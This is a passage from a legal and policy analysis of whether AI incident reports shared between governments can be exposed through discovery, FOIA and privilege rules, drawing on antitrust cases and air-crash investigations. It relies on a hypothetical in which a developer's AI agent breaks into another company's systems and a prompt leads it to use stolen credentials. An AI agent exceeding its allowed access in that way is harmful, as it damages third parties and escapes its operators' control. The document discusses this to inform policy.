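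The facts may limit that ruling. Qualcomm needed the evidence to defend itself against the FTC, which had received it directly from the companies. Shearman & Sterling (2018) argued that such differences reconcile the decision with *Rubber Chemicals*. CAISI would probably not be a party to the plaintiff's lawsuit, and it would have received the analysis from a foreign authority. But a judge who followed the *Qualcomm* reasoning literally would ask only whether an American agency had a copy.

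#### Reports written with lawyers

A developer may also claim that its causal analysis is protected legal work. American law generally protects documents that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, but the party can lose that protection by showing the documents to an opponent. In *Vitamins* the plaintiffs argued that the companies had lost it by submitting papers to foreign governments. The companies replied that the governments had compelled them to submit the papers, according to Quimbee's *In re Vitamin Antitrust Litigation*.

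An AI developer could make the same reply, because Article 55 requires a report. The plaintiff might answer that the law required facts and corrective measures but not the lawyers' opinions. Most federal appeals courts do not let a company show a privileged document to a government and then withhold it from everyone else. English courts are more willing to allow this if the company shared the document in confidence and for a limited purpose.

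#### Company documents in English courts

English courts also order companies to disclose what they told foreign regulators. In a claim by the Consumers' Association, a British consumer group, the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Order (Defendant's Disclosure)* (2023) required Qualcomm to search for its submissions to the FTC and for documents it had given Korea's authority. The order also covered arguments and evidence Qualcomm had given the European Commission.

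The tribunal required disclosure even of documents that had gone to a regulator, and it protected their confidentiality by limiting who could read them. Documents that Qualcomm had marked confidential in the American case went into an "outer" confidentiality ring. Qualcomm did not have to provide confidential information that other companies had produced in foreign proceedings. The parties had agreed on some of the arrangements, and the order mentions no objection from a foreign regulator, so it shows what a tribunal will do when no regulator intervenes.

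An English judge can also order disclosure that would break foreign law. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2019), an Iranian bank was suing the Treasury over sanctions. The Court of Appeal upheld an order requiring the bank to produce customer documents despite the risk of prosecution in Iran. Judges weigh how likely prosecution is against how important the documents are, which is close to the American approach.

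Legislators can remove this uncertainty. In 2014 the EU barred member states' courts from ordering disclosure of leniency statements in damages claims, and the UK adopted a similar rule. Neither has done the same for AI incident reports.

### Evidence from the United States for a foreign case

A US statute, 28 U.S.C. 1782, lets a federal court order a person who "resides or is found" in its district to provide evidence for a foreign or international tribunal. The tribunal or any "interested person" can request the order. Many leading AI developers are in California, so foreign plaintiffs could use the statute to seek evidence from them.

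The main case is *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004). AMD had complained to the European Commission that Intel was abusing its dominance of the computer processor market. AMD wanted the Commission to see documents that Intel had produced in an American lawsuit, but the Commission declined to ask for them. AMD then applied to a California court for the documents under section 1782, and the Commission told the Supreme Court that it did not want the California court's help.

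The Supreme Court held that the Commission counted as a tribunal when it decided competition cases, and that AMD was an interested person even though it was only a complainant. AMD did not have to show that European law would have let it obtain the documents. It also did not need a pending case, as long as a Commission decision was within reasonable contemplation.

However, the statute allows a judge to grant a request without requiring it. The Supreme Court listed four considerations:

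- whether the person holding the evidence is already a party to the foreign case, since the foreign tribunal can then order disclosure itself;
- the nature of the tribunal and whether it would welcome the help;
- whether the request is an attempt to get round foreign limits on gathering evidence;
- whether the request is too intrusive or burdensome.

The California judge then refused AMD's request entirely. Another judge later rejected seven applications by Qualcomm for evidence to use before Korea's competition authority. The authority had objected that American-style discovery would damage its ability to work with outside companies. JD Supra reports that the judge deferred to the authority, while acknowledging that without the evidence Qualcomm would see only the material that supported the case against it.

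Under the reasoning in *Intel*, the AI Office might also count as a tribunal when it decides whether to fine a developer. The company whose systems the agent entered could then complain to the Office and ask a California court for the developer's internal documents. If the Office wrote to the judge that it feared the request would disrupt its investigation, the judge would probably refuse the request.

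Section 1782 would be less useful to a plaintiff suing the developer in London, because the English court can itself order the developer to disclose documents. The plaintiff has a better reason to use the statute against an American company that is not a party to the case, such as a cloud provider that holds the agent's logs. The plaintiff could not use it to get documents from CAISI, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Al Fayed v. CIA* (2000) that the statute does not cover federal agencies. The statute also excludes privileged material.

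### Documents held by a US agency

In an American lawsuit, the plaintiff could send CAISI a subpoena, a formal demand for documents. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which, like most federal departments, has rules that require the plaintiff to explain what it wants and why. The Supreme Court approved such rules in *Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), holding that a court could not punish an official for obeying a department's order to withhold the documents.

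If the lawsuit is in a state court, the state judge generally cannot enforce a subpoena against a federal agency, so the plaintiff would have to challenge the refusal separately in federal court. If the lawsuit is in federal court, the outcome depends partly on the circuit. Some appeals courts apply the ordinary discovery rules to an agency's refusal, while others overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Under the second approach, the need to keep CAISI's staff testing models instead of searching files for a private lawsuit might be enough reason for it to refuse.

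#### Privileges the agency could claim

A federal agency has several privileges, and they fit an AI incident report to different degrees:

- **State secrets.** This privilege covers information whose disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department must claim it personally, and if the judge accepts the claim, no need for the evidence can outweigh it.
- **Law enforcement.** A judge weighs the harm to investigations against the plaintiff's need. In 2010 a court used this privilege to protect the Justice Department's notes of interviews with employees of Micron, a chip company that had applied for leniency.
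- **Deliberative process.** This privilege protects officials' advice and opinions before a decision, but a strong enough need can overcome it.

The Micron notes were in the government's own files, while the companies held the disputed documents in *Vitamins*. Because of this difference, the AI Office's assessment would be better protected if CAISI held it than if the developer did. But CAISI does not enforce laws, so it would have to rely on the Office's investigation to claim the law enforcement privilege. The alternative ruling in *Methionine* gives that argument some support because it applied the privilege to the Commission's interests.

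CAISI could also claim the deliberative process privilege for the Office's opinions, and a judge might apply it to foreign papers more flexibly than courts have applied FOIA's Exemption 5. That argument is uncertain because the privilege exists mainly to protect decisions by the US government.

No settled privilege covers an unclassified document just because a foreign government sent it in confidence. Miller and colleagues cite a restatement of US law under which confidential testimony given abroad with an assurance of privilege stays privileged in an American court. But they regard privilege as a fallback, because governments have had mixed results with it. CAISI would probably ask for a protective order as well.

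#### The reach of state secrets

The state secrets privilege can cover an accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military aircraft crash asked for the Air Force's investigation report. The Supreme Court accepted the government's claim of secrecy without reading the report. The Air Force declassified it decades later. It described safety failures and contained little or nothing about the secret equipment on board. A government could be tempted to make a similar claim about an embarrassing AI incident report.

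In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court extended the same deference to information about foreign partners. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, used section 1782 to seek evidence from two former CIA contractors for a Polish criminal investigation. The Court would not let them confirm whether the CIA had run a secret prison in Poland, though the European Court of Human Rights had already found that it had. The Supreme Court reasoned that confirmation by people so close to the CIA could damage the trust of foreign intelligence services.

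CAISI could cite *Zubaydah* if it had received the causal analysis through an intelligence channel. Its argument would be much weaker if a consumer-facing regulator had sent the report and it concerned a commercial agent. The decision also matters for contractors that help CAISI test models, because a plaintiff can subpoena them directly and the government may have to intervene to claim the privilege.

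### Public interest immunity in England

English law deals with sensitive government evidence mainly through public interest immunity. A minister signs a certificate explaining how disclosure would harm the public interest. Since *Conway v Rimmer* (1968), the judge makes the final decision, weighing that harm against the needs of justice. If the immunity applies, neither side can use the document in the case.

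An English judge can order someone outside a lawsuit to disclose documents if they are likely to help one party or harm another, and if the order is necessary to decide the case fairly or save costs. A judge can also make a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, named after a 1973 case, which requires someone who got mixed up in another's wrongdoing, even innocently, to give the victim information. Binyam Mohamed sought this kind of order to get intelligence documents from the Foreign Secretary.

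#### The Binyam Mohamed case

Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, was arrested in Pakistan in 2002 and later sent to Guantánamo Bay. In 2008 he faced possible charges before a US military commission, which could have sentenced him to death. He said he had confessed because he was tortured, and his lawyers believed that the British government had documents supporting him.

The High Court found that British officials had been involved in the alleged wrongdoing, because they had questioned Mohamed in Pakistan and later sent the Americans information and questions. The United States eventually gave the documents to his lawyers through American proceedings. The remaining dispute was over seven short paragraphs of the High Court's own judgment, which summarised what American officials had told British intelligence about Mohamed's treatment.

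The Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, wanted those paragraphs kept secret. He certified that publication would create a real risk of serious harm to national security, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Mutual confidentiality between intelligence services trumped by open justice requirements* (2010). He relied on originator control, which the judges called the "control principle". The High Court first accepted his view, then changed its mind in October 2009. The Court of Appeal's *Mohamed, R (on the application)* (2010) records that all three judges agreed the paragraphs should be published.

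The government argued that releasing the paragraphs could damage intelligence sharing whatever they contained. American officials had warned that they might reconsider how much intelligence they shared, and ministers argued that losing that intelligence could lead to deaths. Ministers also thought judges were badly placed to predict how another government would react. In their view, no ally could rely on a British promise of confidentiality if a British court could release the ally's information whenever it considered the contents harmless.

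Mohamed's lawyers and several news organisations argued for open justice, the principle that courts should give their reasons in public. The paragraphs bore on whether British officials had known about serious mistreatment, and they named no agents and revealed no secret methods. The United States also seemed unlikely to endanger British lives because an independent court had published a few paragraphs about arguably unlawful conduct.

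The appeal judges accepted that originator control was important and that they should normally defer to ministers on national security. But they refused to treat originator control as an absolute rule of law. In another prisoner's case in December 2009, an American judge, Gladys Kessler, had published detailed findings about Mohamed's treatment. Miliband told Parliament that without those findings the government would have won the appeal.

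The decision is therefore a narrow precedent for publishing an ally's secrets, but it establishes that an originator's objection cannot bind an English court. Prior publicity weighed in favour of disclosure, whereas in *Zubaydah* the US Supreme Court protected a fact that much of the world already knew.

#### The Justice and Security Act 2013

After the Mohamed case, ministers argued that allies had lost confidence in Britain's ability to protect their secrets. Much of their evidence was secret, so outsiders could not easily check it. Parliament responded with the Justice and Security Act 2013, which made two relevant changes.

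Section 17 stops courts from using *Norwich Pharmacal* orders and similar non-statutory powers to disclose "sensitive information", so Mohamed's original request would fail today. Sensitive information includes anything held by, obtained from or relating to an intelligence service. A minister can add other information by certifying that disclosure would harm national security or the UK's international relations, and a court can review the certificate only on limited grounds.

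The Act also allows courts in civil cases to hold closed hearings on material whose disclosure would damage national security. The judge and the government see the material, but the other party is represented by a special advocate who normally cannot discuss it with them after seeing it. Supporters say this lets a judge consider evidence that public interest immunity would exclude. Many special advocates opposed the change as unfair, because a party cannot properly answer evidence it hasn't seen.

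The two changes cover different kinds of AI incident report. A minister could issue a certificate under section 17 to protect the AI Office's causal analysis on the ground of international relations alone, but a closed hearing would require a threat to national security. If the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, had passed the analysis to the UK institute, section 17 would cover it without a certificate. Neither change abolishes public interest immunity or stops courts from using their statutory power to order disclosure from people who are not parties to the case.

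### The plaintiff's chances in the hypothetical case

No published ruling in an AI lawsuit seems to have decided whether a plaintiff can obtain what a developer told a foreign regulator. The lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in could raise the question, because the AI Office has sent OpenAI requests for information and a plaintiff might ask for OpenAI's answers. For now, the competition and intelligence cases are the best guide.

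#### In an American court

Suppose the developer is American and the company whose systems the agent entered sues it for negligence in California. The judge would probably order the developer to produce the relevant logs, with a protective order covering users' messages and unfixed weaknesses. The judge would probably also order it to produce the causal analysis if that explains something the logs and staff emails do not. Unlike the correspondence in *Rubber Chemicals*, the analysis originated in the United States and is directly relevant to the case.

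The developer's best chance of withholding the analysis would be to show that lawyers had prepared it for litigation and that reporting it had not waived the resulting protection. A letter from the AI Office would help if it cited Article 78 and explained why disclosure would make future reports less useful. A general complaint that the document is confidential would help little, as the Commission learned in *Vitamins*.

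The developer may never have received the Office's assessment, in which case the plaintiff would have to subpoena CAISI for it. CAISI could refuse under its department's rules and tell the plaintiff to get the facts from the developer. The reasoning in *Payment Card* supports that refusal, since the assessment is the Office's own work and the developer's conduct matters more to the lawsuit than a regulator's opinion of it. The reasoning in *Qualcomm* weighs against refusal because CAISI would already hold a copy. A judge might well read the assessment in private before deciding.

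#### In an English court

If the company sued in England, the developer would have to disclose documents that the court considered relevant and proportionate. As in the Qualcomm case, the developer could not withhold the causal analysis merely because it had given it to a foreign regulator. The judge could restrict the technical passages to a confidentiality ring. If the developer's lawyers had prepared the analysis, it would be more likely to remain privileged than in most American courts.

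The UK AI Security Institute could resist an order to disclose its copy of a document by arguing that the developer was a party and had the same document. That argument would not work for the AI Office's assessment, but a minister could claim public interest immunity for it, using a letter from the Office to show that disclosure would harm its investigation or make it less willing to share information. The judge would give weight to that evidence but would still ask whether the plaintiff needed a regulator's opinion to prove negligence, which can usually be proved without one.

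| Document | From the developer, US court | From CAISI | From the developer, English court | From the UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact sheet | Probably ordered if it has a copy | Possible, but other sources may suffice | Probably ordered if it has a copy | Possible, but other sources may suffice |
| Causal analysis and logs | Probably ordered under restrictions, unless privileged | Less likely while the developer has them | Probably ordered under restrictions, unless privileged | Less likely while the developer has them |
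| AI Office's assessment | Unavailable if it never received a copy; otherwise probably refused | Uncertain; refused if the state secrets claim succeeds | Unavailable if it never received a copy; otherwise uncertain | Probably refused |

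## Evidence from air accidents on whether the risk of exposure deters sharing

Air accident investigators have exchanged sensitive evidence across borders for decades, and some of it has become public under US public-records law. Fear of exposure has changed how investigators handle foreign evidence, but there is little sign that it has stopped governments from sharing such evidence.

The argument for keeping shared reports secret has four premises:

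1. People report failures candidly only if the law protects what they say.
2. Sending a report abroad exposes it to a second country's records law and courts.
3. Fear of that exposure makes governments share less.
4. The safety lost through less sharing outweighs the accountability lost through secrecy.

If all four premises are true, governments should keep shared incident reports secret. American, British and EU law all show that shared reports can be exposed abroad, though how much is exposed varies with the document. The other premises depend on how people behave and on what the public gains from disclosure.

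### The 1995 crash in Colombia

On December 20, 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 from Miami hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. Colombia led the investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, also took part.

The NTSB had complete access to the evidence, but Colombia decided when to release it. FOIA had no exception for this arrangement, so anyone could have requested whatever the NTSB held. The NTSB therefore avoided bringing any information about the accident into its buildings, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments of 1996* (1996). The committee wrote that this made it harder for the NTSB to investigate effectively.

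The fear of exposure clearly did harm, because it led the American recipients not to keep the evidence, but the committee did not report that Colombia had withheld anything. CAISI could similarly keep the AI Office's causal analysis from being disclosed under FOIA by sending someone to read it in Brussels without taking a copy, but its researchers could not then use the logs to test other models.

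The committee was recommending a change the NTSB had asked for, and it did not estimate how much the practice had slowed the investigation. Still, an agency would be unlikely to work in such an inconvenient way unless it took the risk seriously.

According to the same Senate report, the aviation industry collected safety data but did not share it with the NTSB because companies feared that the public would get it. FOIA already exempted some voluntarily supplied data, but the NTSB could choose whether to use the exemption. Congress then barred the NTSB from releasing voluntarily supplied safety information unrelated to an accident investigation if the agency finds that disclosure would inhibit people from supplying more.

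The committee said it hoped the change would encourage companies to share more. Its report therefore records why companies withheld data before the ban, but not whether they supplied it afterwards.

### The two-year rule

Congress dealt with the Colombian problem in October 1996. The provision is now subsection (f) in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1114*, usually cited as 49 U.S.C. 1114(f), and it works as follows:

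- The NTSB may not disclose records about its part in a foreign aircraft accident investigation. The ban also binds any agency that receives the information from the NTSB.
- The NTSB must release the records when the investigating country issues its final report or two years after the accident, whichever comes first.
- The investigating country can authorise an earlier release.
- The NTSB can refer to the information in safety recommendations at any time.

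According to its *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*, the NTSB treats the provision as a ground for refusing FOIA requests under Exemption 3. Officials can refuse without classifying the information or predicting what harm its release would cause.

The ban on onward disclosure fills a gap in some of the other FOIA statutes. The Federal Trade Commission's statute, for example, probably would not protect a copy that the commission passed to CAISI.

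The exception for safety recommendations lets the NTSB warn the public before it can release the evidence. If a foreign crash revealed a dangerous part, the NTSB could recommend that airlines replace it without waiting for the investigating country's consent. Temporary secrecy therefore reduces safety less than it might seem to.

The rule keeps the NTSB's records secret for at most two years, and for less time if the investigating country issues its report sooner. Colombia issued its report on the Cali crash in 1996, so the rule would have kept the NTSB's records secret for about a year at most. The limit also prevents a country from keeping the American records secret indefinitely by never finishing its report, a situation that arose after a 2022 crash in China.

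### China Eastern flight 5735

#### The crash and the recorders

On March 21, 2022, China Eastern flight 5735 was flying from Kunming to Guangzhou when it dived from about 29,000 feet into a hillside. All 132 people on board the Boeing 737-800 died. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) led the investigation, and the NTSB joined it because American companies had made the aircraft and its engines.

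Search crews found the cockpit voice recorder two days after the crash and the flight data recorder on March 27. Both were badly damaged. By April 4 the voice recorder was at the NTSB's laboratories in Washington for downloading, according to AIN's *Cockpit Voice Recorder from China Eastern 737 Sent to U.S* (2022). The flight data recorder went there too.

China thus sent the most important evidence to a country that had limited the secrecy of such records for 26 years. This is probably the strongest evidence against the claim that exposure deters sharing. But China had a pressing reason to accept the risk. American investigators are reputed to be the world's leading experts on reading recorders after a crash, according to an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal. A government with less need of foreign help might have kept the evidence at home.

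Some of the findings reached the press well within the two years. On May 17, 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to American officials, data from the recorders suggested that someone had crashed the aircraft deliberately. A statute that forbids officials to disclose information cannot prevent every anonymous leak to journalists.

#### China's silence

The CAAC published preliminary findings in April 2022 and short updates in March 2023 and March 2024. It reported nothing wrong with the aircraft, the crew's qualifications or the weather, and gave no cause. It published no update in 2025 or 2026 and has not issued a final report.

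In 2025, a Chinese citizen asked the CAAC for information about the investigation. A letter that later circulated online appears to be the CAAC's reply. It refuses the request because disclosure might "endanger national security and social stability", as translated in *China Eastern MU5735* by the aviation blog Fliegerfaust. Fliegerfaust treats the letter as genuine, but the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle wrote on May 1, 2026 that it had not been able to confirm that.

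#### The release under FOIA

In January 2026 a Chinese citizen sent the NTSB a FOIA request for any final report or technical summary. The NTSB replied on April 29 and put the material on its website on May 1. According to Fliegerfaust, the agency had found 2,818 relevant pages and released 1,959 of them, along with spreadsheets and flight data files.

The NTSB withheld the rest under the ordinary exemptions for companies' proprietary information, internal deliberations and privacy. The end of the two-year period therefore removed only the special protection for foreign investigations. If a similar rule covered AI incidents, a developer's trade secrets could stay exempt after the time limit.

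The released material included emails between the NTSB and the CAAC, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *NTSB data reveals crucial details of China Eastern 5735 crash*. The investigators who wrote them presumably did not expect them to become public.

NTSB engineers had completed the main document, a 33-page report on the two recorders, in July 2022 with help from CAAC staff. It showed that while the aircraft was cruising, both engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" within about a second of each other. The autopilot disengaged almost at once. About three seconds later someone pushed a control column forward, and the aircraft dived and rolled through at least 360 degrees. The flight data recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet, 23 seconds after the engines lost their fuel.

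Chen and Broderick reported in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB's analysis identified no technical fault that would explain the crash. The switches lock in position, so a pilot cannot easily move them by accident. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, said the control wheel's back-and-forth movement during the roll suggested that two people were fighting over it. John Cox, a safety consultant and retired airline pilot, agreed that there were signs of a struggle but called the evidence "not overwhelming or totally conclusive" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash*.

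The data do not show who moved the switches or why. The NTSB stressed that it was not leading the investigation, according to AVweb's *NTSB Data Points To Fuel Cutoff In Deadly China Eastern 737 Crash*.

#### The cockpit audio

The voice recorder might show who did what, because a backup battery kept it running after the flight data recorder stopped. NTSB engineers repaired its damaged connections and recovered the sound. They gave the files to the CAAC and kept no copies, according to View from the Wing's *Pilots Shut Off Both Engines Before China Eastern 737 Crash*. A FOIA request to the NTSB therefore can't obtain the audio, and China alone decides whether to release it.

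American law might have protected the recording anyway. Section 1114(c) bars the NTSB from publishing any cockpit recording from an accident it investigates, although it must publish the relevant parts of a transcript at a certain stage. It is less clear how those rules apply when another country leads the investigation, a question the NTSB avoided by keeping no copy.

As in 1995, the surest way to protect the information was for the American agency not to have it. The two-year rule let the NTSB keep flight data and technical reports in its own offices, but the NTSB did not keep the most sensitive item. China may have insisted on that, or it may have been the usual way of helping a foreign investigation. If China did insist, fear of exposure limited what the NTSB could keep but did not stop the cooperation.

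#### A broken promise or a known limit

China could have known about the two-year limit that the release applied. The limit ended on March 21, 2024, nearly two years before the request arrived. By then China's consent was no longer needed, and the law required the NTSB to release the records, subject to the other exemptions, regardless of any promise its officials might have made.

China could still cite the international standard, which requires investigators to get the lead country's express consent before they publish. But the United States has formally told other governments that it does not fully follow that standard. The FAA's *Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* lists where American practice departs from the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. It says that the United States supports the principle of consent,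 but that its public access law "does not consider or require" consent. The document also sets out the two-year rule.

The current version of that list dates from after the crash, so it does not prove what Chinese officials read in 2022. But the statute had been public since 1996, and the NTSB's regulations on international investigations, available on FindLaw, refer to it. A government sending evidence to Washington could easily have checked it.

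#### Later cooperation

There is no public sign so far that China has refused to work with American investigators because of the release. China's foreign ministry and the CAAC did not answer The New York Times' questions about the data. Chinese social media platforms deleted posts about it, which limited what people in China could read but did not affect the NTSB's access to information.

Only seven months have passed, and major accidents are rare, so China has had few chances to react. It might also react in ways that outsiders would not notice, such as reading the recorders from the next crash in its own laboratories, or letting the NTSB work on them only if the agency kept no flight data either.

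The 2022 leak and the 2026 release might also have different effects, because a government can plan for a two-year limit but not for an official who tells a newspaper about the findings after two months.

### The international bargain in Annex 13

The consent rule comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The annex provides for secrecy during an investigation and requires publication at the end. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, summarises the current edition. The country where an accident happens must investigate it or delegate the task. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and the country where its operator is based, can each appoint a representative to take part.

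The lead country should publish its final report within 12 months if possible. If it cannot, it must issue a public statement on each anniversary of the accident. Until the lead country publishes, the other countries must keep what they learn confidential. For example, under the rules of CARC, Jordan's aviation regulator, investigators may not publish a draft report, or any document they obtained during an investigation, unless the country that conducted the investigation has expressly consented or has already released the material.

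The other countries accept secrecy partly because they expect it to end. Under the consent rule alone, China's silence would have kept the evidence from flight 5735 secret indefinitely. Late reports are also common. Fliegerfaust reports that, according to IATA, the airlines' trade association, countries completed only 63% of reports from investigations begun between 2019 and 2023 in line with their obligations.

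Under the current edition of Annex 13, if the lead country does not publish promptly, a participating country can ask for permission to release a statement on safety issues. If that country receives no reply within 30 days, it should publish the statement after coordinating with the other participants. The lead country can still refuse permission, and a statement on safety issues would reveal much less than the NTSB's 1,959 pages.

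American law therefore goes further than Annex 13. It sets a date after which the lead country's refusal no longer matters, and it makes the underlying records available to anyone who asks.

### European reports and flight MH17

Europe protects its aviation reports much more firmly. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others must report dangerous events ("occurrences") within 72 hours. They can also report lesser concerns voluntarily. National authorities copy the reports into a central EU database, which safety authorities and accident investigators in every member state can read. The system is close to what governments might want for AI incidents, since each report automatically reaches many countries.

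The regulation's preamble says that reporting depends on trust between the person who reports and the authority that receives the information, and that this requires strict confidentiality. It also asks member states to take the need for confidentiality into account in their freedom of information laws.

The Dutch broadcaster RTL tested those rules after a Russian-made missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. In 2018 RTL asked the Dutch government what it had known, and requested the 2014 occurrence reports about Ukraine. The responsible minister found three in the Dutch database and refused to release them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* (2024), RTL's two main arguments were that the regulation required only "appropriate" confidentiality, which should not mean a total ban,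 and that the press has a special role in informing the public about a matter as serious as MH17.

The court ruled against RTL in January 2024, holding that neither the public nor the media has a right to see information that national authorities hold about such occurrences. In its press release, *Disaster involving flight MH17* (2024), the court called the confidentiality "justified and proportionate". Member states can still publish anonymised reports, and they must publish a yearly safety review.

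The ruling shows that sending a report abroad need not add much risk of exposure. A French occurrence report in the Dutch database has the same protection from records requests as in France, because one EU regulation covers both countries, but an AI incident report sent from the EU to the United States would pass between two unrelated legal systems.

The case is weaker evidence that disclosure would reduce reporting, because the court was deciding whether EU law justified the secrecy and did not measure how pilots behave. EU legislators thought exposure would damage trust, and the judges accepted that as a legitimate reason to keep the reports confidential.

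The EU gives less absolute protection to evidence from a formal accident investigation. If a foreign investigating authority asks, Regulation 996/2010 protects what its investigators provide. But a court or another competent national authority may release it if the benefits outweigh the harm to that investigation and future ones, including harm to international cooperation. This rule is less predictable for a foreign government than the American one, because the evidence could be released after six months or never.

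The news organisations NOS, RTL and de Volkskrant lost a related case in April 2026. They had sought minutes of ministers' meetings and internal cabinet reports from the days after the crash. In *Nederlandse Omroep Stichting and Others v. the Netherlands* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether the government's partial refusal violated their freedom of expression. The court found that the Dutch authorities had given proper weight to the relevant principles, according to Dutch News' *Government can keep MH17 cabinet papers secret, court rules* (2026).

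The public had other sources of information about MH17. The Dutch Safety Board published a long report in 2015, and a Dutch court later convicted three men after a public trial. Keeping particular documents secret is easier to defend when an investigation has explained the event. China has given no such explanation to the families of those who died on flight 5735.

### Protection from publicity and from punishment

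Protection from punishment may also matter more to candour than secrecy does. In the Associated Press story on flight 5735, Cox explained that pilots are often reluctant to admit mental health problems because they may lose their medical certification. Getting it back can take months or longer, during which the pilot earns nothing. These pilots have a strong reason to stay silent even if nobody publishes what they say.

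The EU rules on occurrence reports address both fears. Authorities must keep the reports confidential and may not use them to attribute blame or liability. The AI Act offers developers confidentiality but no protection from fines, so a developer could write a guarded causal analysis even if it were certain that no journalist or plaintiff would read it. If so, better secrecy between governments would do little to make AI incident reports more candid.

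### The case for disclosure

The families have the most obvious interest in disclosure. Fliegerfaust writes that relatives of the flight 5735 victims received compensation but went four years without an explanation. The release gave them evidence their own government had withheld, although it did not identify who had moved the switches.

Disclosure also lets outsiders check an investigator with a conflict of interest. China Eastern is state-owned, and the CAAC both oversees Chinese aviation and leads the investigation. If the CAAC had missed warnings about a pilot, secrecy would protect the CAAC itself. Governments can have similar conflicts over AI. If the AI Office had ignored an earlier complaint about the agent in the hypothetical case, its assessment might show that, giving the Office its own reason to keep the assessment secret.

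The release also benefits other airlines and their passengers. Manufacturers have delivered more than 7,000 aircraft of the same type, and people who fly in them have an interest in knowing that the data showed no mechanical fault. The release also revived discussion of how airlines handle pilots' mental health. Secrecy can delay such discussion for years, even when it does not delay an urgent repair.

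A serious argument against releasing evidence before the investigation ends is that readers may draw conclusions the incomplete data cannot support. Online speculation has centred on one of the three pilots by name, although the flight data do not identify anyone. That pilot's family cannot use the cockpit audio to respond, because only China has it. Extracts from an AI agent's log could mislead people in the same way if they left out the agent's instructions.

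Permanent secrecy is hard to justify on this evidence, but a temporary delay seems reasonable. Investigators can finish interviews and analysis in private and still issue urgent warnings, and the public eventually learns what happened. A time limit could still deter a government from sharing a report it wants to keep secret forever. Flight 5735 suggests that some governments will accept the limit when they need help badly enough.

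### How AI incidents differ

No treaty obliges a government to investigate an AI incident, publish a final report or let the developer's home country take part. After a plane crash, China could not easily have excluded the United States from the investigation of an American-made aircraft. The EU AI Office has no comparable obligation to CAISI, and if it fears that FOIA will expose its assessment, it can withhold it. Fear of exposure may therefore reduce sharing more in AI than it has in aviation.

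Without a duty to issue a final report, governments also have no obvious point at which to end secrecy. The AI Office might fine the developer, close the case quietly or leave it open for years. A law modelled on section 1114(f) would have to rely mainly on its fixed limit of two years, which may be too long or too short for AI. A developer might fix or withdraw the agent within months. But if it had released the model for anyone to download, people could keep running the faulty version long after the limit passed.

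Published details of an AI incident can also do more damage than those of an air accident. Pilots already know that the fuel switches stop the engines, so the data from flight 5735 gave an attacker little help, and an attacker would need access to a cockpit to use the switches. If the causal analysis of an AI incident described a prompt that made the agent use stolen credentials, anyone with access to the same agent could try it, perhaps against thousands of companies at once. This danger is a reason to withhold the technique while it still works, but not the date of the incident, the harm or the developer's delay in responding.

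Aviation and AI also differ in who reports. European aviation relies on many thousands of pilots, engineers and controllers, any of whom may decide not to report a mistake. A small number of large companies file most reports about the most capable AI models, often because the law requires it, so exposure is more likely to make those reports vaguer than to reduce their number. Aviation is a closer comparison for an engineer who reports a problem against their employer's wishes, because that engineer can stay silent and may lose their job by reporting.

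Secrecy can also hide more about AI incidents than about air accidents. The crash of flight 5735 was public knowledge, so a citizen knew what to ask for and which agency to ask. If an AI agent enters a company's systems and leaves, perhaps only the developer, the company and a few officials will ever know, and a journalist would not know to request a report.

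## How to share incident information with less risk of exposure

Governments can reduce the risk of exposure by sending less information or by changing the receiving country's law. Officials can send less without new legislation, but the recipient learns less. A new law could protect a full report, but a legislature has to pass it, and a badly drafted law can let an agency hide its own mistakes.

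### Deciding what to send

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way for the UK and US institutes to decide what to give the international network of safety institutes. If sharing something would build trust, agreement or capacity, the institute asks two questions. Could the information advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked? Is it sensitive or proprietary? The answers place it in one of three tiers:

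| Tier | Answers | What to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | No to both | Share by default | Incident definitions, evaluation standards |
| "Gray Area" | Unclear on at least one, yes to neither | Decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods, test results after a model's release |
| "High Trust" | Yes to at least one | Keep from the network, perhaps share with chosen allies | Detailed cyber incident reports from AI companies, model weights |

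Detailed cyber incident reports are in the most restricted tier because they can reveal how to break into a leading AI company and steal its models. Thurnherr accepts that sharing them would also let other institutes prepare early for the misuse of a stolen model. The proposal does not rule out sharing less detailed reports.

Thurnherr was thinking of attacks on AI companies. In the hypothetical case, the developer's own agent was the intruder, but the causal analysis still belongs in the top tier because it describes training methods and unfixed weaknesses. The fact sheet could go in the lowest tier once the AI Office has removed the description of how the agent got in.

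The two questions help a sender judge how much harm a leak would do, but not whether the recipient's law might force a release. The UK may trust Canada and the United States equally, but Canada has a firm exemption for foreign confidences and the United States has no general one. A sender should therefore also ask whether the recipient could lawfully refuse a request for the document.

### Removing names and other details

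A fact sheet can warn hospitals and banks about a fault without naming the developer. But the remaining details may still reveal who the developer is, and AI has made it easier to work this out.

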